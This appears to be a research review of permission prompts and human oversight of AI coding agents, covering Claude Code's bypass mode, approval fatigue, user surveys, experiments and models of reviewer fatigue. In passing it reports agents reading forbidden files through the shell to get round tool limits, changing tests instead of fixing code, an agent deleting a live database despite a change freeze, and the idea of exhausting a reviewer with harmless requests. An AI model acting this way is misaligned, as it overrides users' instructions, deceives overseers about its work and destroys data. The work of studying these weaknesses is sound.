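Claude Code's bypass mode stops nearly all permission prompts. Users of coding agents often call this kind of setting YOLO mode, for "you only live once". Users can start bypass mode with an option called "dangerously skip permissions", and Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated container or virtual machine. Deny-rules still block commands in this mode, and ask-rules still produce prompts. Claude Code also asks before it deletes the user's home folder or the root of the file system, although users can turn that prompt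 off too, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

### Why a rule for Python allows almost anything

Because Python runs whatever code it receives, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run tests, but also delete a folder or upload a password. The agent can write any action into a script and run it under the rule. Anthropic considers such rules, and similar ones for Node, which runs JavaScript, essentially equivalent to allowing every shell command.

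A rule that allows Python also weakens deny rules. A rule against reading a certain file applies to Claude's own file tools and to shell commands that Claude Code recognises, but not to a script that opens the file directly. Programs that run other programs cause the same problem. For instance, devbox runs commands inside a project's development environment, so a rule allowing "devbox run *" also allows "devbox run rm -rf .", which tries to delete everything in the current folder.

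Narrow rules are safer but often fail to stop the prompts. *Stop asking me* (2026) describes a developer's templates, which had more than 80 patterns for individual commands, and a week spent testing different ways of writing them. Claude Code still asked for permission because it often chains commands together, as when it moved to a project folder, fetched the latest changes with the version-control program Git and listed the first five. The developer concluded that Claude Code compares each rule with the whole chain.

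According to Anthropic's documentation, however, Claude Code checks each part of a chained command separately but always asks for approval when a command both changes folder and runs Git, whatever the rules allow. If the software already worked this way when the developer tested it, no set of narrow rules would have stopped the prompt in that example. A user who doesn't know about this exception may well give up on narrow rules and allow everything.

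### How many users do it

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, according to Anthropic. Anthropic also reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node. If the last two figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, about 1.5% of users had written only narrower rules. If they are shares of the people who had written rules, about 24% of all users had given the agent nearly unlimited permission.

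Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is weaker evidence of lost oversight, because it includes users who sensibly clicked once to stop questions about the test suite. It also includes anyone who has ever done either, so it can rise as people keep using the product even if their habits stay the same. The share of users with hand-written rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, perhaps partly for the same reason.

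The clearest sign that users switch permission prompts off is that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, though a small group of heavy users could account for many of them. Anthropic also doesn't separate sessions inside containers, where it recommends bypass mode, from sessions on a developer's own computer, where the agent can reach all their files.

The 97% approval rate for permission prompts covers only the prompts that users still saw. Developers who had allowed Python or switched to bypass mode answered few prompts or none. If these were the least patient users, the remaining ones were probably more careful than average, and they still approved nearly everything.

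Switching permission prompts off can be reasonable for someone who no longer reads them, since prompts can become useless as the user catches fewer problems. But the setting also removes prompts the user would have read, so someone who turns on bypass mode because of a hundred questions about tests won't be asked about a live database either.

Auto mode restores some of the lost review. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores allow-rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, so a user with a rule allowing Python commands may get more scrutiny than in Manual mode. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was making its engineers more likely to skip the checks. Auto mode has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is effective, but the figure doesn't show how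 many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

### Reasons that developers give

For the study *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers.

| Answer | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
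| Checks requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Sometimes reduces or skips review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload | 42.1% |
| Has become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
| Skims requests | 33.6% |
| Refuses blanket permission and prefers to be asked each time | 22.4% |
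| Approves requests by default | 20.6% |

The researchers recruited volunteers through their own contacts, social media and online forums, so people with strong opinions about agents may be over-represented. People also tend to overestimate how careful they are. Nearly half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, but Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands.

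The survey's 42.1% figure combines time, fatigue and information overload, but the interviews give examples of each. One developer said that approving everything by hand defeats the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, with three hours left before a deadline, would have the agent generate the code, test it and ship it unread. A third worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests looked familiar.

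Some of this reflects judgment about risk rather than carelessness. In the survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. Practitioners also care whether an action can be undone. The closest survey figures concern deletion, which 69.2% were less likely to allow and 23.4% would never allow. One interviewee prefers to delete files personally and relies on backups and Git to recover from mistakes. The researchers suggest that prompts state whether and how the user can reverse the action.

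They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. "Don't ask again" has this weakness because tired users are the most likely to click it, and for shell commands the resulting rule stays in force after they have rested.

### Shortcuts for checking finished work

Developers who don't judge each action beforehand may still check the result. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers set limits in advance and planned tasks with the agent, but rarely watched it work. They did most of their checking afterwards, relying on shortcuts.

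Many developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that its code was correct. Others skimmed the changes and the agent's explanations for anything odd. Developers tended to trust the agent when they worked with unfamiliar technology, even though they were then least able to spot its mistakes. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same task and felt safer if they agreed, which helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

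Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can read. The shortcuts may often be good enough for judging code, but they are much weaker for judging actions. A program can pass all its tests even if the agent that wrote it also copied a password to a public website. The agent's plan won't mention the password if copying it was a mistake, and others may have seen the password by the time the developer reviews the work.

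The interviews are also more than a year old. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect is why live monitoring was rare. People have more reason to watch agents that work for hours, but they also have far more to read.

### Do experienced users neglect oversight?

New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and after roughly 750 sessions they do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's research. But experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work in response to a message), compared with 5% for new users.

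Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee agents. New users approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* gives this interpretation some support, since 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. But 40.2% also said they let it run with little active monitoring.

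The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns could also come from longer turns. If an experienced user's turns last twice as long, 9% per turn means fewer interruptions per hour of work than a new user's 5%. Anthropic's published figures don't show whether longer turns explain the rise. Many interruptions may also be unrelated to safety, such as when a user stops the agent for choosing the wrong design.

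The experienced users are also an unusual group. The chart in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent would probably have stopped using it much earlier, so the trend may partly reflect who stayed. Anthropic adds that some of the change may reflect users switching from the default of manual approval because they prefer a more independent agent.

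Interrupting an agent can replace approving its actions only when its mistakes are reversible. If the agent deletes a database that has no backup, the damage may be complete before anyone reads the command, so turning off prompts leaves even an attentive user less protected.

### What reports of damage show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The reports covered 13 tools, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The collection excludes duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

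The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels. A report could have several causes.

User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't include enough information for the user to judge the action. Six reports involved both. Of the incidents and attacks whose reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% caused total or partial permanent loss.

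The 80 reports are about 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode. This does not mean bypass mode adds no risk, because the reports cover many tools and include flaws that never harmed anyone, and users who had switched the prompts off might not admit it in a complaint. The study also cannot measure how much harm prompts prevent, because a user who refuses a dangerous command has nothing to report.

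It does give evidence against trusting filters that look only at a command's text. In 77 reports, the agent could get around a limit on its built-in tools by using the shell, for example by reading a forbidden file with an ordinary display command. Some reports also give reason not to rely on passing tests, because the agent had changed what the tests checked instead of fixing the program.

### Prompts that don't show effects

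Even a user who reads every prompt may not be able to tell what a command will do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. In an example from Zhong and colleagues that resembles Willison's, the prompt shows an ordinary build command, but a malicious package's build script reads the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers.

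In another example, they asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense one-line script that checked whether the file existed, changed it and searched the result. The menu included an option to stop asking about the editing command "sed -i". That command can change any file the user has permission to edit, so a user who chose the option just to finish this correction would have allowed far more than that.

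Uninformative prompts limit how much users catch, even when they aren't fatigued. They also make careful review laborious, because the user has to open the script and everything it calls. Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. Their counts show that both problems occur in the reports, but not that one causes the other. The interviews with practitioners are better evidence about motives. Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that shows what a command changed and lets the user undo it.

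### Was there a prompt?

Accounts of well-known accidents don't always include whether the user saw a prompt. In December 2025 a user reported asking Claude Code to tidy up the packages in an old project. The agent ran a command that deleted the user's entire home folder, including the Mac's password store, and the data could not be recovered. The second-hand account in the Japanese trade publication @IT leaves out whether prompts were on, so the user may have approved the command or been in bypass mode.

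One of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected describes an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the home folder instead, because a tilde stands for the home folder in the shell. A prompt might not have helped much, since the dangerous command differs from the harmless one by a character or two. Claude Code now prompts before deleting the home folder, but only for the shell's own deletion commands, so a Python script that does the same thing probably wouldn't trigger the prompt.

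The cause is clearer in another of the 290 reports, which involves the coding tool Cursor. The user had turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. This was reasonable for one job, but the protection stayed off afterward, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

In the 2025 Replit case, the safeguard was only an instruction. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with Replit's agent when it wiped his live database and destroyed more than 1,200 records. According to @IT, he had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent 11 times not to make any, but it decided that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix. @IT's second-hand account mentions no confirmation request, though there may have been one, and nothing in it suggests that the software enforced the freeze.

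An instruction to ask first can fail in the same way, because the agent has to remember and follow it. In 56 of the 290 reports, the agent didn't follow the user's instructions. It ignored them in 38 cases, and in 28 they had dropped out of its working memory when the tool condensed a long conversation (some reports involved both). According to Anthropic's documentation, written instructions influence what Claude tries to do but not what Claude Code allows. An ask-rule produces a prompt even in bypass mode, whatever the agent remembers, but only for commands the rule covers.

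## An experiment comparing three ways of giving permission

An ask-rule guarantees that the user sees a question, but not that they will answer it carefully. An allow-rule or deny-rule sets the answer in advance, so it doesn't depend on the user's attention at the time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people who don't work in software would write such rules, and whether the rules would protect them better than two other designs.

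Yan recruited American adults through an online testing service, excluded software industry workers, and paid each participant $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. The analysis covers 113 people, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day that included sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. The user's requests called for 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with a budget.

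One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an automated reviewer let eight actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, this reviewer couldn't block anything itself, so the participants made every refusal.

Participants in the third group first wrote four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Under each rule, the assistant would act automatically, ask first or never act. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the four categories, and the assistant did them without asking.

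### Fewer requests, but not more scrutiny

The table compares the three groups. The time is the average per person, including the time spent writing rules.

| | Approving every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Confirmation requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of requests that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
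| Total time | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than asking for approval of each action, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 32 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, but that gap was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Participants allowed nearly all the required actions under every design, so the groups that blocked more overreach weren't simply refusing everything.

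Standing rules cut the number of requests by about 40% but saved only 13 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By subtraction, writing the rules took about 31 seconds. If people behaved the same way on a second day under the same rules, that day would take about 98 seconds, compared with 142 for approving every action. This is why Yan expects the savings to add up.

The groups with fewer requests refused a smaller share of the overreach they saw, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a large number of requests were the main reason for careless answers. Participants with the automated reviewer approved 46.1% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% for those asked about every action, even though they spent about 12 seconds on each request instead of 8. The extra time may only mean that the reviewer had removed the requests that were quickest to answer. These participants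 also knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure, and 70% of their requests were overreach, but neither fact made them stricter than the participants asked about every action.

Eighteen requests in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment can't show what happens when a user goes from 200 requests a day to 20. It does show that reducing the number of requests isn't enough to make people examine the rest.

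Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable differences between groups. A user's sense of control is therefore poor evidence that a design protects them.

### Most of the rules said "ask"

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 standing rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Under these rules, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions became confirmation requests, and participants approved 133 of them (66.8%). Another 15 overreach actions ran automatically. Participants had individually approved nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead.

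The table shows how often participants approved each overreach action when the assistant asked.

| Overreach action | Approving every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
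| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Some of these approvals weren't mistakes, since calling the airport can hardly hurt anyone and a traveller may want the insurance. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, whether or not the participant minded. The pattern holds without the phone call, with overall approval rates of 32%, 40% and 61%.

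People had a reason to avoid firm rules because the categories were broad. A rule that never allows spending also blocks the ride the person asked for, while one that always allows it also lets the agent buy the lounge pass. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, but also 11 actions that the task required. In the private information category, "never" would not have blocked anything the task required, because both actions were overreach. Participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

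Many people also chose "ask" when they seemed to have a firm preference. Before the simulated day, every participant answered two example questions about each category. In 22 cases, someone in the standing-rules group answered both with "automatically" or both with "never". They made that answer a rule in 11 of these cases and chose "ask" in 10. Yan concludes that "ask" looks like a cautious middle option but only postpones the decision to a moment when people often approve.

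### Who saw the requests

The approval rates of 66.8% and 40.3% don't come from comparable sets of people. Everyone in the group that approved each action saw all seven overreach requests, whereas participants with standing rules saw an overreach request only if their rule said "ask". The ten people who had ruled out any access to private information never saw the request to read their messages, so only people with milder views saw it. People who had allowed everything in a category didn't see its requests either, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Yan therefore treats the difference as an association, not an effect of writing rules.

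Selection can't explain the whole gap. Even if participants would have refused all 46 overreach actions that their rules settled without a question, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. With about 35 people in each group, a 14-point gap may be barely distinguishable from chance. The comparison of all blocked overreach, 39.6% against 59.6%, isn't affected by selection because it counts every action, whether or not the user saw a request.

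The experiment also can't show why people with standing rules approved more, and Yan did not ask them. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the real dangers, or treated each request as a formality they had asked for. Participants approved 24 of the 56 overreach requests that matched an example they had earlier answered "never" to. That could be carelessness, or a sensible change of mind once they saw the details.

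### Limits of the experiment

Yan first assigned participants to the three designs at random, then added people only to the standing-rules group because it had fallen behind. These later recruits make up 19 of the group's 35 people, and they may have differed from the earlier ones. When Yan repeated the analysis on the first wave alone, standing rules still blocked 25 points less overreach than approving every action, so the later recruits didn't create the result. But that analysis had only 16 people in the standing-rules group.

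The assistant followed a script, and participants had no money, messages or reputation at stake. People might refuse a lounge pass more often if they had to pay for it. The analyses of individual rules and approvals were exploratory. Yan alone wrote the actions, decided which were overreach and analysed the answers, though the study's materials include the records and analysis code, so others can check the analysis. Narrower rules, such as a spending limit or a list of trusted recipients, might have persuaded more people to commit themselves.

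Yan assigned each action in the simulated day to its category by hand, but a working system has to decide for itself whether a tool spends money or deletes something. Yan built a model-based classifier for this and tested it separately on 120 tools. A simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and stopped 4% of the tools it should have allowed. When the classifier sent uncertain cases to the user instead, it interrupted 7% of harmless tools and still missed 11% of those it should have blocked, so some overreach would get past even a user who had chosen "never".

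### Why these participants caught more than Claude Code's testers

When Yan's participants were asked to approve every action, they refused 59.6% of the overreaching ones, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. The 46-point gap is surprising because an overreach such as a lounge pass is much less alarming than a dangerous command.

Yan's participants answered 18 requests, while the coding testers answered hundreds. This difference explains little of the gap, because the coding testers caught only about 17% even early in their sessions.

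The base rate differed much more. Seven of Yan's 18 actions (39%) were overreach, while each coding tester saw one planted command among routine prompts. As in the visual search experiments, rarity may have made the testers less willing to refuse. Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of this effect. Yan's participants refused 5.9% of the required actions, and Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of ordinary prompts. If the usual bell curves apply and the testers resembled those users, making the testers as willing to refuse as Yan's participants would have raised their catch rate only from 13.6% to about 22%. The rest of the gap would have to come from Yan's participants being better at telling bad requests from good ones, an ability that rarity can also weaken.

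The wording of the requests probably helped Yan's participants tell them apart. For each request, they read a plain-language description of what would happen, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and saw the tool's technical name only if they clicked an icon. Coding agents usually show the command and leave the user to work out its effect. Zhong and colleagues identified this as a factor in 31 reports of damaged files or security weaknesses. Because Yan used the same wording in all three groups, the experiment can't measure how much the wording helped.

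Like the students in the app-store experiment, Yan's participants knew roughly what to look for. Several of the example questions described the overreach almost exactly, such as whether the assistant should buy an optional pass "you didn't ask for". Their only job was to judge requests, while the coding testers also had a programming task to finish. Plain wording and advance knowledge of the danger seem the most likely explanations for the gap. A coding experiment could test the role of wording by describing half of its planted commands by their effects and leaving the other half as they appear now.

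### Learning permissions from past choices

People rarely commit to firm rules, so another approach is to infer the rules from their past decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a model that predicts whether a user would let an agent share a piece of personal data with a tool. They asked 203 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 permission questions, in areas such as travel, health and finance, by choosing to always share, share once, refuse once or always refuse. A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

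The model combines two methods. Collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film and shopping recommendations, finds people who made similar choices and predicts that the user will agree with them. A language model then predicts the user's answer to a new question from the most confident of these predictions, the user's earlier decisions and some facts about the user. Wu and colleagues trained the system on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, rotating the questions until they had tested it on all of them.

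The model's predictions matched 85.1% of the users' choices. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model answered only the cases it was most confident about, but those were 25.9% of the total, so the user would still have to decide the other three quarters. For a new user with no recorded decisions, accuracy was 66.9%, and decisions from one to four earlier queries raised it to 77.7%.

A program that always allowed sharing would have been right 69.3% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test allowed it. The model did worse than that for new users. With a full history it did clearly better, but it still allowed sharing in 15.2% of the cases where the user had chosen to always refuse, or about 350 of 2,319 refusals.

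The test also left out every answer that applied only once. On average, participants chose "always" for about 34% of the data and "never" for 11%, so more than half of their answers left the decision open for next time. Yan's participants also left it open when they chose "ask". The accuracy figures therefore cover only lasting decisions, which are probably easier to predict.

Wu and colleagues argue that prediction works because people are consistent. For entertainment and smart-home data, about 85% of participants allowed everything or refused everything. For shopping, finance and travel, only 32% to 44% did. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the same data, describes preferences that vary widely between people and, for the same person, between situations. For example, someone may share their location with one app but not another. Both descriptions can be right if people are consistent mainly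 where little is at stake. The model was always right about hobbies and fitness goals, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details. Most of its errors on payment details were refusals where the user would have given permission, which is the safer kind of error.

### Approvals that record fatigue

Learned permissions are only as good as the decisions they are learned from. The warning about repeated approvals in *Let the Agent Do It?* also applies to them, because an approval clicked out of fatigue looks the same in the training data as one that reflects a preference.

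*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that faces this problem. Hedwig updates a statistical model after each of the developer's decisions. Five approvals of changes to one file make it less likely to ask about that file in later sessions, and three refusals on another file make it ask more. When Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on invented histories, it inferred from an approval rate of 90% or more that the developer wanted fewer interruptions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, so by this standard the typical user wants fewer interruptions, whether or not they read the prompts.

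Hedwig has some protection against this. It applies fixed prohibitions before the learned model, records how carefully the developer reviews changes, and lets the developer withdraw a learned permission. But its evaluation covered only 11 file operations for each invented developer, and another language model decided which of them needed a question. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four operations that the judge had selected, while Claude Code with written instructions asked about two. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four times, although the judge had selected no operations. The test used no real developer's history, so it can't show what Hedwig would learn from someone who approves requests without reading them.

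A model that learns from tired users could make the effects of their fatigue permanent. If it copied the decisions Anthropic's testers made after fifty prompts, it would refuse only 5% of dangerous requests at any time of day. A developer may recover overnight, but the model would keep making the same decisions, and since it would no longer ask about those actions, the developer would have fewer chances to correct it. The training data would also contain few refusals. At an approval rate of 97%, 500 prompts produce about 15 refusals, and some of those will be unrelated to danger.

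This objection applies less to Wu and colleagues' data, because their participants answered only a few questions, had just described their privacy concerns, and saw warnings that the agent might ask for unnecessary data. Even so, participants who mistook unnecessary data for necessary data agreed to share it 78% of the time, and a model that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat those mistakes. The 85.1% accuracy of the study's model is also weak evidence of how a model would perform if it were trained on clicks made in the middle of other work.

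According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, learned permissions could fade over time, unlike an "always allow" button. That would remove old mistakes, but a user who is still tired would soon replace them with new ones. Yan suggests that the agent use repeated approvals only to propose a narrow rule, such as permission to message one particular person without asking. The user then accepts or rejects it, so a habit becomes a rule only after a deliberate decision. But the proposal is also a confirmation request, so users may approve it just as quickly unless the agent makes it when they aren't waiting for a task to finish.

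## How many requests to make: two models and a worked budget

Standing rules and learned permissions still leave some decisions to the user, so a developer has to choose how many confirmation requests an agent sends and when. Two models published in 2026 calculate this. The first minimises the time a user needs to finish a task, and assumes that the user checks every request equally well. The second assumes that people check less well after a certain number of requests, in which case asking about every action can let more dangerous actions through than asking about some of them.

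### Checking an agent's work at the cheapest moments

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) begins with a study of eight people supervising agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel or filling a shopping cart. For four of the tasks, they could check only at the end. If the result was wrong, they usually went back to the start of the agent's record and looked at each step until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the work from that point. Zhou and colleagues call this sequence confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. Seven of the eight were unhappy with checking only at the end.

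Checking after every step wastes time when the steps are right. Checking only at the end can mean a long search and a lot of repeated work, because the model treats every step after a mistake as wrong too. To find the best schedule in between, suppose the user has confirmed the work up to step i and will next check after step j. T[i, j] is the expected time this choice costs until the whole task is correct, and V[j] is the lowest expected time still needed once step j is confirmed:

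T[i, j] = confirm + P(no mistake) × V[j] + Σ P(first mistake at m) × (diagnose + correct + redo + V[m − 1])

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j at which the first mistake could have happened. Diagnosing means inspecting steps i + 1 to m one at a time, and redoing covers steps m to j. After the repair, only the work up to step m − 1 counts as confirmed in the model, so the remaining time is V[m − 1]. V[i] is the smallest T[i, j] over all possible next checks j, and V is zero once the user has confirmed the final step. The calculation therefore starts at the end of the task and works backwards.

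Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, which the agent gets right with probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Each confirmation, each inspected step and each redone step takes one unit of time. They leave out the time needed to explain a mistake to the agent, because it doesn't depend on when the user finds the mistake.

The last cell, T[4, 5], covers only the fifth step. Confirming it takes the user one unit of time, and there is an 85% chance that the task is then finished. Otherwise the user inspects the step (one unit), the agent redoes it (one unit), and the expected time still to come is again T[4, 5]. So T = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + T), which gives 0.85 × T = 1.3 and T ≈ 1.53.

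Once step 3 is confirmed, the user could check after step 4 and again after step 5, at an expected cost of 3.06 units. Checking both steps together lowers this to 2.39, because it saves a confirmation and both steps are right 72% of the time. Working backwards through the earlier steps gives a schedule with checks after steps 2 and 5 and an expected cost of about 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking after every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The early check is worthwhile because the first two steps are the least reliable and everything later depends on them.

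In a simulated 16-step task, the model's schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got at most 70% of steps right, and only one check, at the end, when it got 99% right. The number of checks seems to matter more than their exact position. When Zhou and colleagues tried placing checks at random at many different frequencies, the best frequency did almost as well as their schedules.

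### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did each kind of task in two ways, with checks at the calculated points and with a single check at the end. The calculated checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. The average confirmation also took 38% less time, because participants had to think only about the most recent steps.

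The saving was about 29% for early mistakes and 2% for mistakes in the middle, but the extra checks made tasks with late mistakes 4.5% slower. Every task in the comparison contained a mistake. At the accuracy rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of tasks would contain none, and the extra checks would only add time to those, so the saving in ordinary use would probably be smaller than 13.54%.

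Much of the saving was also waiting time. Participants spent more time confirming than with a single check, but they saved more than that because the agent had less work to redo. A user who does something else while the agent works would care less about the wait and more about the interruptions.

### Where the schedule fails at an approval gate

The calculation assumes that the user notices every mistake, at the fiftieth check as well as the first. But the eight people in the first study missed a mistake in 5 of their 40 trials. The 48-person test lasted about 15 minutes per participant, too short to show much about fatigue.

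The model also assumes that the agent can redo any step. If step 3 sends a payment, the formula can represent this only with a very large penalty for redoing that step. The best schedule would then include a check just before the payment, so that a mistake in step 1 or 2 couldn't force the agent to pay twice. But a mistake in the payment itself would incur the same penalty under every schedule, because the user checks each step only after the agent has carried it out. The model therefore doesn't describe an approval gate, which has to stop the agent before it acts.

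The model also reduces checks as the agent becomes more reliable. That is sensible for a 16-step shopping task, but an agent that is right 99% of the time can still make an error as serious as deleting a database. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that time is the only loss they count, and they suggest that future versions include mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

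### A reviewer who wears out

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the gate itself. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and a person decides about the rest. The person's catch rate r depends on l, the number of requests they have received so far:

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous request among the first 25. The catch rate then falls to 90% at the 30th request, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th on.

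Turan applied this curve to 125 coding-agent actions that he had labelled by hand. Of these, 83 were dangerous, meaning they needed a person's approval or should never run. He then varied the guard's threshold to see how many dangerous actions got through.

| Capacity C | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the agent asks about everything |
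|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A dangerous action gets through if the guard scores it too low to trigger a request or if the reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold reduces the guard's misses but sends the reviewer more requests. If all 125 actions trigger requests and C is 25, the guard misses nothing, but the reviewer catches one in five of the dangerous actions among the last 61 requests.

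Asking about everything looks much better if the reviewer never tires. Turan also scored thresholds by their errors alone, counting a wrongly allowed action from the most dangerous group as 50 times as bad as a needless question. The best policy by that score was to ask about almost everything, because his guard separated dangerous actions from harmless ones too poorly to let many run without review. The case for asking less therefore depends entirely on the assumed fatigue curve.

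Turan says that this is a simulation and that he didn't fit the curve to real people. The percentages also depend on the mix and order of the actions. Two thirds of his actions were dangerous because he deliberately chose hard cases. In ordinary work nearly all requests are harmless, so the safest share to ask about would probably be far below 64%. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly through the list, asking about everything with a capacity of 25 would have let about 52% of them through instead of 57%. Turan also notes that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so more dangerous actions would get through than in his simulation.

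An attacker who can make an agent send many harmless requests could use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives.

### Where the idea comes from

Turan takes the idea of a tiring reviewer from research on learning to defer, in which a system decides case by case whether a model or a human expert should answer. Most of that research, though, treats the expert's accuracy as constant.

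*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption in a method called FALCON. Its simulated expert improves during a short warm-up, then declines along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. Each case sent to the expert adds one unit of workload, and cases the model handles add none. The workload resets to zero in the next session, to represent a night's rest. On four image collections, FALCON was more accurate than existing methods at every reported split of the work between model and expert, but the experts in those tests were also simulated.

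Capacity limits come from an earlier method, DeCCaF, which gives each reviewer a maximum number of cases and weighs misses and false alarms by their cost. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that without such limits, a system would send every case to its best reviewer, who couldn't handle them all. With teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, DeCCaF lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. The analysts' performance stays constant until they reach their limit, whereas reviewers in Turan's curve keep answering past their capacity, but less and less carefully.

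### How closely people follow such a curve

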